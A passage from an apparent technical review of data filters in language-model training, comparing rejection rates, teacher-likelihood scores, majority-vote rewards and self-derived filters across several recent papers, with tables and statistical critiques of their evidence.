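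The filter can also reject attempts in which the agent learns from its mistakes. An improvement of 0.15 in drug-likeness earns about 0.77 points, so an attempt with three invalid molecules followed by that improvement totals −0.73. Such an attempt could easily fall into the lowest quarter, even though its last step is what the model should learn.

### Repeated actions in coding agents

Loops can also appear in attempts that succeed. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, trained coding agents on attempts that a student model began and a stronger expert model finished. They kept only attempts whose final code passed all the tests, and trained the student to imitate the expert's part. They then removed any attempt in which the agent

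- took the same action, with the same arguments, three times in a row, or
- used file-reading commands at least 20 times in a row.

Some of the programming problems were easy enough that an agent could get stuck in a loop and still solve them, so the tests alone did not exclude these attempts. The researchers trained models of two sizes with and without the repetition filter and measured the share of real software problems they solved.

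| Model and benchmark | Attempts removed | Before training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SWE-bench Lite | 8.46% | 13.3% | 17% | 11% |
| 32B, SWE-bench Verified | 3.63% | 31.2% | 40% | 36.4% |

Without the filter, the smaller model ended up worse than before training, although every attempt it learned from had passed the tests. The larger model still improved, but by 5.2 points instead of 8.8.

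This comparison isolates a repetition filter better than POLO's does, and it covers two model sizes. But each gap is only about 18 problems, out of 300 in SWE-bench Lite and 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the standard error of each difference is about three percentage points. The gap for the smaller model is about twice that, and the gap for the larger one is only slightly above it. Testing both versions on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a single score for each version doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

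It is also unclear how the repetitive attempts harmed training. Lauffer and colleagues argue that long runs of nearly identical actions have an outsized effect on the gradient and teach the model to loop. However, they excluded the student's actions from the loss, so the model could learn to loop only from repetition in the expert's part. The smaller model's expert was an open model prone to loops, but the larger model's was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the larger model, the researchers' analysis of failures, which used GPT-5 to classify unsolved attempts, does not support their explanation. With the filter, 18.1% of unsolved attempts ended without a submission, and 53.7% of those were stuck in a loop, or 9.7% of all failures. Without the filter, the model solved fewer problems but did not get stuck more often, with 13.6% of failures ending without a submission and 51.2% of those stuck in a loop,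 or 7.0% of all failures.

Both rules can also catch sensible work. An agent that reads a 2,500-line file 100 lines at a time needs 25 consecutive reads, and an agent that suspects a test fails at random has good reason to run it three times in a row.

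## How strict the quality threshold should be

Moving a filter's threshold changes how many trajectories it rejects, so developers can train the same model at several settings and compare the results. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Filter, Then Reweight*, did this for on-policy distillation. Their method, FiRe-OPD, scores each of the student's trajectories by the average log-probability that the teacher assigns to its tokens:

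s(y) = (1/n) Σₜ log P(yₜ)

Here n is the number of tokens and P(yₜ) is the teacher's probability for token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the teacher gives every token a probability of 80%, the score is −0.22. If it gives one token in ten a probability of 1% and the rest 80%, the score falls to −0.66. The trainer ranks the trajectories in each batch and, by default, drops the lowest 20%.

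The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Li and colleagues argue that a teacher's guidance is unreliable on text it would be unlikely to write, even if that text is right. For example, a student might solve a geometry problem with coordinates where the teacher would use similar triangles. Halfway through the calculation, the teacher's most probable next token may belong to a different solution. The filter would then reject a correct attempt because the teacher's guidance on it is unreliable.

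### A sweep of rejection rates

The researchers distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher into a four-billion-parameter student and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the average score and the scores on three of the benchmarks: AIME 2024, the February 2025 HMMT competition, and the much easier MATH-500.

| Trajectories rejected | Average of eight | AIME 2024 | HMMT February | MATH-500 |
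|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.99% | 56.92% | 28.33% | 93.54% |
| 10% | 58.53% | 57.92% | 28.33% | 93.60% |
| 20% | 60.83% | 60.83% | 32.08% | 93.73% |
| 30% | 58.75% | 55.42% | 29.58% | 93.45% |
| 40% | 58.08% | 55.00% | 26.25% | 94.05% |

Raising the rejection rate from 20% to 40% lowered the average score by 2.75 points and the AIME and HMMT scores by 5.83 points each. Li and colleagues conclude that rejecting 10% keeps too many unfamiliar trajectories, while rejecting 30% or more discards useful ones.

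The evidence that 20% is the best rate is weaker than it looks in the table. The other three rates all score slightly below no filter, whereas a gradual trade-off would probably make 10% or 30% helpful too. The researchers also varied two other settings, using the 20% run as the reference in both comparisons, and it had the best average each time. A single lucky run could therefore explain all three peaks, and the paper gives only one score per setting.

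All the runs in the table also used token weights, which emphasise tokens where the teacher is confident and the student is uncertain. Without these weights, the 20% filter raised the average by only 0.6 points, from 58.70% to 59.30%. The weights alone added 0.3 points, and the two together added 2.1. Filtering and weighting may reinforce each other, but the extra gain again depends on the one run that scored 60.83%.

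In *R3S* (2026), the score changed more smoothly as a prompt filter became stricter. The method trains a model to translate mathematics problems, and a translation can earn zero reward either because it is bad or because the model can't solve the problem in any language. The filter therefore removes problems that the model seldom solves in English. The final score was 44.1% without a filter, 46.6% with a required solve rate of one sixth, 47.4% at one third and 45.3% at one half. The strictest setting made the rewards more reliable but left too few problems to learn from.

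### How well a teacher guides unfamiliar text

In *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested the premise behind FiRe-OPD's score more directly. They gave a frozen four-billion-parameter teacher model the correct solution in its prompt and measured how often its most probable next token matched the solution's next token.

The teacher's accuracy was 80.4% when the text so far was the correct solution. It fell steadily to 3.8% as the researchers replaced more of the earlier tokens with random ones. When they instead replaced the correct text with attempts by the untrained student, accuracy was 6.5%, even though the teacher could still see the solution.

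Random tokens are much stranger than an unusual solution, so the researchers also examined 200 attempts from a partly trained student. They located the first token that differed from the reference solution and measured the teacher's accuracy after that point. The teacher matched 20.5% of the remaining tokens when the difference came about a fifth of the way through, and 82.7% when it came in the last tenth.

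This measure treats every departure from the reference as an error. If the student adds one harmless word, all the later reference tokens are out of position, and a teacher that continues the student's sentence sensibly is marked wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the teacher's predictions stop matching the reference solution, which does not always make them bad guidance. It is stronger evidence for rejecting garbled attempts than for rejecting correct ones that use another method.

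The experiment also shows that a percentile threshold can do little early in training. The untrained student's answers matched the reference exactly only 1% of the time, so rejecting the worst 20% would raise that share to at most 1.25%. Yang and colleagues keep every answer and add ordinary training on the reference solution, reducing the weight of that training as the student's attempts become more like the solution.

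The choice of score can matter as much as the cutoff. *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared scoring trajectories by the teacher's likelihood with scoring them by the density of positive-advantage tokens, which are more probable under the teacher than under the student. Scoring by density worked better under both a strict and a lenient rule. A trajectory that is very probable under the teacher can contain little to correct, but a likelihood score would still rank it near the top.

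### Partial credit for hardware assertions

A strict filter can also leave too little data. In *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter student to turn English descriptions of circuits into formal assertions, such as one requiring an acknowledgement within three clock cycles of every request. A larger teacher, which could see the reference assertion, gave token-by-token guidance on the student's own attempts.

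A program checks whether the reference implies the student's assertion and whether the student's assertion implies the reference. If the reference allows three cycles, an assertion that allows five is weaker and one that allows only one is stronger. The method assigns each attempt a weight:

- 1.0 if the two assertions are equivalent
- 0.6 if the student's is weaker
- 0.4 if the student's is stronger
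- 0 if neither implies the other, or if the checker can't decide

It then divides each weight by the sum of the weights for that prompt. If one equivalent attempt and one stronger attempt are accepted, the equivalent one gets 71% of the influence and the stronger one gets 29%. If only the stronger attempt is accepted, it gets 100%. Partial credit therefore has its largest effect on prompts where the student never gets the assertion fully right.

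The researchers compared this partial-credit rule with no filter and with a filter that accepted only equivalent assertions. The student started at 70.9% on a benchmark of 79 human-written tasks. With one attempt per prompt, the equivalence-only filter raised its score to 71.5%, while unfiltered training raised it to about 78%. With eight attempts per prompt, the equivalence-only filter reached 78.5%, the partial-credit rule reached 78.8%, and unfiltered training stayed near 78%.

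The number of attempts matters because a prompt with no accepted attempt produces no update. If each attempt passes with probability a, the chance that at least one of K attempts passes is 1 − (1 − a)ᴷ. When a is 15%, that chance is 15% with one attempt and 73% with eight. Extra sampling can therefore compensate for a strict filter if the developer has enough compute.

As the student improved, the share of attempts that partial credit accepted rose from about 32% to about 80% by step 200.

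These results are weak evidence about which rule is best with eight attempts. The scores differ by less than one task, each method had one training run, and the 95% interval for partial credit is 69.6% to 87.3%. The researchers also did not test equal weights for all accepted attempts, so the values 0.6 and 0.4 remain guesses.

The strict rule can miss many good outputs. Zou and colleagues separately ran a commercial verification tool on the starting model's answers to the 79 tasks. The tool confirmed all 20 answers that the training checker had labelled equivalent, but it also accepted 36 others. On these tasks, the strict rule would have rejected 64% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

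### When a small leak is too much

Too little filtering can be far more damaging when a model also writes its own training tasks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model both to write short Python programs, as the proposer, and to predict what they would print, as the solver. The filter applied to the tasks rather than the trajectories, and admitted a program only if it ran and printed the same output twice.

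The model started at about 14% accuracy on held-out programs. Three training runs with the filter reached 67% to 71%. Four runs without it fell below 1%, including two that rewarded the solver for matching the program's real output. In those two, the pool had filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the machine, so the reward carried little information. In a small language where every program has exactly one output, the corresponding runs without the filter stayed near their starting accuracy.

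Pu and colleagues then varied how strict the filter was. It always admitted valid programs, and it admitted invalid ones with a probability of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% or 100%. The solver's reward in these runs was a form of self-scoring, the share of its 16 attempts that agreed with each other.

At a leak of 5%, the gap between this reward and the solver's true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out programs fell only slightly, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Held-out accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak of 20%, but only 0.4% at 40%. The average over several kinds of task did not show this drop. At a 40% leak it was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

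The share of invalid tasks in the pool depends on both the leak rate and how many of the proposed programs are invalid. With a 5% leak rate, about 5% of admitted tasks are invalid if half of the proposals are, but 31% are invalid if 90% of the proposals are. The proposer earns a higher reward when the solver fails, so training can shift the proposals towards unpredictable programs and increase contamination even if the leak rate stays constant. An invalid task also stays in the pool once admitted and can produce many groups of trajectories, whereas a bad trajectory in ordinary training usually affects only one update.

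Another run used the strict filter for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 450 its accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the run that stayed strict. This large gap is hard to reconcile with the tiny drop in accuracy when the 5% leak was present from the start. The timing may matter, or training at this leak rate may vary a lot between runs. Either way, the experiment does not support relaxing the filter once training looks stable.

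### Rejecting more than half of the responses

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, rejected about 55% of responses during reinforcement learning and obtained large gains. Their filter measures how much the probabilities of a response's tokens have changed since the model generated it, rather than the response's quality. These changes come from later updates to the model or from a mismatch between the generation and training software.

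For each token, let rₜ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability at sampling. CARM accepts a response if

exp( (1/n) Σₜ |log rₜ| ) ≤ τ

At τ = 1.02, an accepted response's token probabilities may have changed by at most a typical factor of 1.02. CARM takes the absolute value of each token's log-change so that opposite changes don't cancel. If one token has become ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, the geometric mean of their ratios is 1, the same as if neither had changed, but CARM's score is 10. The threshold also limits how many tokens can change a lot. A token with a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.28 has an absolute log-change of at least 0.223, and the average over an accepted response can be at most log 1.02 = 0.0198, so at most 8.9% of its tokens can change that much.

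Zhang and colleagues trained models with four and nine billion parameters on mathematics and averaged their scores on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Filter | Responses rejected | AIME average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 0% | 50.8% |
| 4B | Geometric mean | 55.7% | 69.2% |
| 4B | CARM | 54.5% | 70.4% |
| 9B | None | 0% | 70.4% |
| 9B | Geometric mean | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| 9B | CARM | 52.3% | 77.5% |

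The researchers chose each method's checkpoint by its score on these same AIME problems, which inflates the absolute scores. The gains also appeared on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems that the researchers did not use to choose checkpoints. There, CARM raised the smaller model's score from 22.3% to 42.6% and the larger one's from 45.3% to 49.2%.

On the larger model, CARM and the geometric mean rejected almost the same share of responses, but their scores differed by 3.5 points. A third filter, from *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rejects a response if any token has changed too much. It rejected more responses than CARM and scored lower, by 8.1 points on the smaller model and 3.5 on the larger. This rule is also stricter on long responses. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the limit, the rule rejects 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens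 and 63% of those with 10,000.

Which responses the filter applies to can matter more than the threshold. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open model, describes a mask that rejects outdated responses only if they have a negative advantage, on the grounds that outdated mistakes can mislead the model. When Zhang and colleagues restricted CARM in this way, the larger model's AIME average fell from 75.6% to 60.3%. At the thresholds tested between 1.02 and 1.04, the average varied only from 73.0% to 77.5%.

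A rejection rate of 55% is partly due to the training software. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents a generation program whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. In a test with one update per batch, a 30-billion-parameter model reached a validation reward of 0.534 with this program, while its reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with ordinary software. Every ratio in this test is 1 with the matching program, so CARM would accept every response at any threshold.

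Other systems fall in between. *Sparse-RL* (2026), which saves memory during generation, uses a consistency filter that rejected about 7% of trajectories on average. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) found that the threshold needed for stability depends strongly on how old the data are, so each setting requires a new search. In its tests with data 12 steps old, even the best threshold did not reliably prevent instability late in training.

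### Choosing a rejection rate

A simple model shows why a good rate in one setting can be a bad one in another. Suppose accepting a useful trajectory improves the policy by b, accepting a harmful one costs h, and a trajectory with a given score is useful with probability p. Accepting it pays if p × b > (1 − p) × h, or

p > h / (b + h)

If the harm h equals the benefit b, the filter should accept anything more likely to be useful than harmful. If the harm is nine times the benefit, as it might be when a bad task stays in the pool, the probability p of being useful must exceed 90%. If the harm is only a ninth of the benefit, as it might be when a prompt has just one attempt, p only has to exceed 10%.

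The best rejection rate is the share of trajectories that fall below this cutoff. It therefore depends on b, h, the policy, and how well the score separates useful trajectories from harmful ones. If Zou and colleagues' checker set the right cutoff throughout training, the best rejection rate fell from 68% to 20% in 200 steps, so no fixed percentage would have been right the whole time.

Developers can seldom measure b and h, and formulas offer limited help. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing thresholds for mismatch either treat every token alike or are not derived from the statistics of the mismatch. It is more practical to train at several rates and compare the results on held-out problems.

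These problems should be hard enough that the starting policy solves them only occasionally. In the FiRe-OPD sweep, a developer who looked only at MATH-500 would have chosen a 40% rejection rate, which had the lowest average score and the worst results on AIME and HMMT. Scores for each kind of task should also stay separate, because the combined average in *Survive or Collapse* hid an almost total failure on the task the model was training for.

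The comparison needs a run with no filter and a run that rejects trajectories at random at the same rate as the filter, a control that POLO lacked. All runs should have the same sampling budget, because counting only accepted trajectories can make a strict filter seem to need less sampling than it does.

Detecting small differences between rates requires many problems and repeated training runs. If five rates are equally good and each measured score has a random error of one point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.2 points better than it is. The winning rate therefore needs a second test on problems not used to choose it. Zou and colleagues similarly chose checkpoints using data separate from both the training prompts and the final benchmarks.

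Validation accuracy can be slow to show a problem, so developers should also compare the training reward with true accuracy on a sample of tasks that have reliable answers. At a 5% leak, the gap between reward and true accuracy nearly tripled while validation accuracy fell by less than a point.

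## Outside checks and the model's own scores

In the *Survive or Collapse* runs with a leaky filter, the reward was based on the solver's agreement with itself, so the reward could rise while accuracy fell. Filters have the same weakness when their scores come from the model being trained.

An outside filter applies a rule that stays the same whatever the model learns. Compilers, test suites and answer keys all work this way. A self-derived filter takes its score from the policy, usually in one of these forms:

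- **Perplexity** measures how unpredictable the policy finds a text. If the policy gives every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and at 10% it is 10.
- **Self-grading** asks the policy to judge its own output, for example by comparing the probabilities it gives to the words "good" and "bad".
- **Agreement** takes several answers to one question and trusts the most common.

An outside filter isn't necessarily a good one. For example, a filter that rejects programs shorter than 50 tokens doesn't test whether a program works.

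### When a filter stops filtering

Song and colleagues, whose reweighting formula gives the distribution of accepted outputs, use it to prove a result about self-derived filters. Suppose the filter accepts every output the policy might produce for a prompt with the same probability κ. The acceptance rate is then also κ, and

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × κ / κ = p(y|x)

If a filter accepts outputs at random, the accepted outputs have the same distribution as the unfiltered ones, so training on them is equivalent to training without a filter. This holds for any acceptance rate κ above zero, whether the filter accepts every output or only a quarter of them.

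The theorem assumes equal acceptance and does not prove that self-derived filters will reach it, though they plausibly could. A policy that has narrowed to one style of program assigns low perplexity to nearly all its programs, whether or not they work, so perplexity no longer separates working programs from broken ones. Outside checks can also come close to equal acceptance. If a compiler accepts 90% of a model's programs, filtering raises the probability of each accepted program by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

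Song and colleagues also give a condition under which self-review stays close to outside review. Let ε be the largest difference between the two filters' acceptance probabilities for any output, and let z be the outside filter's lowest acceptance rate on any prompt. The distributions of outputs accepted by the two filters then differ by at most 2ε/z, summed over all outputs. With ε = 0.05 and z = 40%, the limit is 0.25. With the same ε and z = 5%, the limit is 2, the largest difference any two distributions can have, so the bound is uninformative. Self-review is therefore hardest to trust on prompts where the outside check accepts few of the policy's outputs.

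### Five rounds of training on generated code

The same researchers tested both kinds of filter on code models. In each round, the current model writes programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a filter selects 5,000 of them, and 3,000 steps of fine-tuning produce the next model. They compared five rules:

- **No filter.**
- **Compile:** the program passes Python's compiler, which checks syntax without running the code.
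- **Quality:** the program has at least 50 tokens and a repetition rate of at most 0.3.
- **Perplexity:** of 20,000 programs, keep the quarter with the lowest perplexity.
- **Self-grading:** of 20,000 programs, keep the quarter with the highest log P(good) − log P(bad).

SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, started at 29.4% on MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems. Its scores then dropped, whichever rule was used.

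| Round | No filter | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Self-grading | Perplexity filter's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2% | 10.3% | 18.3% | 14.3% | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.1% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 1.9% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

The perplexity filter accepted more programs every round, while the model's score fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. Song and colleagues call self-grading the clearest case of acceptance scores rising as correctness fell, but they list its acceptance rate as 25% in every round, because the rule always keeps the top quarter. The paper says the perplexity filter also keeps a fixed quarter, so it is unclear why that filter's rate varied.

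The pattern did not hold for every model. With StarCoder2-3B, the perplexity filter's acceptance rate barely changed, from 24.4% to 24.2%, while the MBPP+ score halved. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the acceptance rate rose from 17.6% to 23.6%, and the MBPP+ score rose from 4.5% to 10.1%.

The next table gives the scores of all four models after five rounds. The first number in each pair is the score on HumanEval+, another set of Python problems, and the number after the slash is the score on MBPP+.

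| Model | Start | No filter | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 6.1 / 6.9 | 6.1 / 3.2 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 9.1 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 11.4 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 10.1 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 11.0 / 13.2 | 13.4 / 17.5 | 15.9 / 14.8 |

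Every combination, including those with outside checks, scored lower at the end than at the start. Self-grading gave the highest final score on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, while on MBPP+ two models did best with no filter. The differences between filters are small. Of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, SantaCoder solved 17 (10.4%) with self-grading and 13 (7.9%) with the compile check.

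These results show that compiling is a poor proxy for quality, though they don't support a general ranking of outside filters above self-derived ones. A function called "add" that returns a − b still compiles. In a separate test of 500 programs, 89.4% of those written after ten rounds with the compile filter counted as valid, but only 11.4% ran without an error. Another 78.0% stopped because Python could not import a library, which the researchers' looser measure counts as a pass. This error usually occurs in the first few lines, before the program does any of its work.

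Two further experiments give reasons to be cautious about the causes. Replacing 5% of each round's samples with fresh verified data did not help. The model kept 18.0% of its initial score, compared with 24.7% for filtering alone and 36.4% for no filter. Randomly reversing 5% of the compile check's decisions cut the share of its HumanEval score that the model kept from 23.0% to 4.1%, but reversing 20% raised it to 25.7%. This pattern is hard to explain as an effect of noise in the filter and suggests that results vary a lot between runs. The experiment also had no regime that fine-tuned only on human-written programs, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from generated code and how much from repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset.

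Theory also suggests that an imperfect outside check will bring limited gains. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a linear regression model trained repeatedly on synthetic data selected by an outside verifier. The verifier prevents collapse and can bring early improvement, but in the long run the model converges to what the verifier treats as correct. Unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse.

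### Agreement among samples

Many questions have no answer key, so developers use signals from the model itself. *GATES* tests agreement among a model's answers to questions drawn from mathematical documents. The tutor is the same model as the student but has the source document in its prompt. A question enters the dataset only if at least five of eight tutor answers agree. During training, the tutor answers it eight more times, and the question counts only if at least four of those answers agree. The student then imitates the tutor attempts that reached the agreed answer.

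A four-billion-parameter model improved from 46% to 62% on 50 held-out questions, which it answered without the documents. Its average on four mathematics benchmarks, scored by a majority vote over eight answers, rose from 20.2% to 35.4%. Without the training filter, it reached 54% on the held-out questions, or four fewer correct answers, and 31.1% on the benchmarks. That run still used questions that had passed the five-of-eight agreement test, so the comparison measures only the benefit of a second agreement test.

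The filter seems to have made the model more consistent but not more accurate on a single try. When the model gave one answer, always choosing the most probable token, *GATES* averaged 40.0% on the benchmarks, and imitation of all tutor attempts averaged 40.3%. The signal also comes partly from outside the model, because the document supplies information that the student lacks. On the training questions, the model scored 70.1% with the document and 35.8% without it.

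*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* uses no document. If at least half of the policy's eight attempts at a problem give the same answer, the method puts the longest of those attempts in the teacher's prompt as if it were a reference solution. The teacher, a frozen copy of the initial model, then guides the student token by token on the attempts that gave other answers.

With extended reasoning turned off, the average score over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 49.5% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 43.6% to 54.3% for an eight-billion-parameter one. Self-distillation from real solutions reached 46.3% and 52.0%. With extended reasoning on, the gains were only about two points. Each of these self-distillation scores comes from the best of six checkpoints, chosen on the same benchmarks, and the researchers have not yet repeated the runs.

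How the method used agreement made a large difference. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the majority answer barely improved the same models, which scored 41.8% and 43.5%. When the teacher saw only the agreed answer, without the reasoning, the larger model finished below its starting score.

The larger model did best with the loosest threshold tested, scoring 58.6% when 30% of the attempts had to agree, 57.1% at 50% and 44.4% at 90%. With eight attempts, a 90% threshold requires all eight to agree, which leaves no disagreeing attempt to correct and so nothing to train on. The 90% score is therefore close to the untrained model's 43.6%, and it is weak evidence about the quality of strict labels.

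### When agreement tracks the truth

Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers there are from 10 to 50, including both ends. The answer is 41, but six of eight attempts subtract 10 from 50 and answer 40. Six votes pass the threshold in both methods:

- *GATES* would train the student to imitate the six wrong attempts and discard the two correct ones.
- The unsupervised method would show the teacher a wrong solution and use it to "correct" the two correct attempts.
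- GRPO with a majority-vote reward would give each wrong attempt an advantage of +0.58 and each correct one −1.73.

How well a filter based on agreement works depends heavily on whether attempts make the same mistakes. Suppose eight independent attempts each have the same chance of being right, and the filter accepts an answer that at least five of them share.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Wrong attempts | Accepts the right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepted answers that are right |
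|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Spread evenly over ten answers | 59.4% | 0.005% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | All give the same answer | 59.4% | 17.4% | 77.4% |
| 40% | Spread evenly over ten answers | 17.4% | 0.04% | 99.8% |
| 40% | All give the same answer | 17.4% | 59.4% | 22.6% |

Agreement can therefore pick out correct answers even from a model that is usually wrong, as long as its mistakes differ from one another. When the mistakes coincide and the model is wrong more often than right, the filter lowers accuracy, here from 40% for a single attempt to 22.6%.

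Mistakes can also coincide across prompts. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this matters more, because a batch of prompts produces one update to shared parameters. They estimate that in a batch of realistic size, the other prompts' gradients cause more than 99% of the change in the model's output on any one prompt. If wrong labels push the parameters in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the correct signal grows in proportion to the batch size.

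To test this, they reversed some of the correct labels and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, corrected for sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. When they instead reversed 20% based on length, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses correct, the cosine fell to 0.29. Reversing 31% this way lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. A token limit that treats long correct attempts as failures produces a similar pattern of errors.

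Majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses in this test, but the cosine was still about 1 because the vote's errors were specific to individual prompts. Even so, Wilson and colleagues found that training with an answer key raised accuracy more. After 20 steps, a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, measured by majority vote over 64 answers, had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with the vote reward and to 84.5% with the key. The gap between the vote reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 when the model trained on the vote reward, and stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 when it trained with the key.

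Longer training gives small shared errors more time to grow. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single prompt, rewarding the policy's most probable answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training on agreement at first worked about as well as training on true labels, but the models later optimised consistency at the expense of correctness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), majority-vote rewards helped only a model with extra mathematical pretraining. A general model trained on science questions improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

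Developers disagree about whether the labels should come from the current policy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to the policy producing its own rewards, and reports more stable training when the rewards are separated from the policy. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen copy of the initial model were nearly as accurate as the current policy's votes but produced far less of the correct update. Both findings can be true because Wilson and colleagues measured only the early part of training, and collapse tends to come later.

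An outside check can also help before self-training begins. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on written-out reasoning whose final answers were correct. The model could then learn from majority votes, which the standard instruction-tuned version had failed to do.

### Signs of a failing filter

A filter may accept more of a model's outputs over time because the model is improving, as happened with the partial-credit checker of Zou and colleagues. When the filter is derived from the model itself, acceptance can also rise because the outputs have become more uniform. Only an outside measure of accuracy can distinguish the two cases.

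*From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked agreement and accuracy while training a seven-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, with majority votes as labels. The share of attempts that agreed with the majority quickly reached its limit, and accuracy then levelled off at around step 125. With true labels, agreement rose much more slowly. In a run from *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), the model's most likely answer after collapse was the same letter for every multiple-choice question. An agreement test would pass most of those questions, even though the model's accuracy was 12%, compared with 10% for uniform guessing.

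A filter that always keeps the top quarter of outputs has the same acceptance rate however well it selects. Developers can instead run an outside check on a sample of accepted and rejected outputs. If both groups pass equally often, the filter isn't selecting for what the check measures. Song and colleagues found something close to this with Qwen2.5-Coder. In the fifth round, 32.0% of the programs the self-derived filter accepted passed the loose execution test, compared with 33.4% in the run with no filter.

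In the extreme case, a filter never rejects anything, so its decisions carry no information. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes such a filter in robotics, where a simulated humanoid was learning to lift one leg. A gate made the movement larger whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians, and it approved all seven increases as fast as its schedule allowed. The average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, but the lifting hip missed its target by about 1 radian, and the robot kept both feet on the ground. Averaging over ten joints and the whole movement hid the failure, just as averaging a score over thousands of tokens can hide one fatal error in a proof.

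Bora recommends logging every rejection and treating a filter that has never rejected anything as unvalidated. Zero rejections could also mean that the model has mastered the task, so a developer might add some outputs known to be bad and check whether the filter rejects them.

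## When the filter rejects useful exploration

A filter is especially likely to wrongly reject new approaches, because they often look worse than familiar ones at first. Suppose a model usually solves counting problems by listing cases, but in one attempt in a hundred it builds the count up from smaller versions of the problem. The model has had little practice with this method, so the attempt is long and repetitive, and is likely to contain an arithmetic mistake. Its answer would then not match the answer key, and the filter would reject it even if the method would work better than listing cases on harder problems.

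Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) measured part of this effect in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. They asked a four-billion-parameter model for 20 solutions to each programming problem, each different from all the earlier ones. The first solution passed the tests 78.7% of the time and the twentieth 61.6%, and the pass rate varied a lot in between.

### What the model loses

| Rejected output | Usual reason for rejection | What the model could have learned |
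|---|---|---|
| Correct answer by an unusual method | Too long, too repetitive or unlikely under a teacher | That the method works |
| Wrong answer with a sound idea in it | Fails the answer key | How to start solving the problem that way |
| Ordinary wrong answer | Fails the answer key | What to avoid |

The training method determines which of these losses matter. An ordinary wrong answer is not useful for fine-tuning on accepted outputs, but reinforcement learning can use it as a negative example. However, GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole attempt, so even without the filter, it would discourage a sound idea along with the mistake that made the answer wrong. A teacher that scores each token could, in principle, encourage the idea and correct the mistake.

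### Rare long answers and falling entropy

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to stop reasoning models from writing ever longer answers to problems they already solve. They sample 32 answers per problem. If all 32 are correct, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the lengths and cut off any answer at μ + 3σ tokens, if this removes at least 32 tokens. The verifier then rescores the shortened answer, which no longer counts as correct if it has lost its conclusion.

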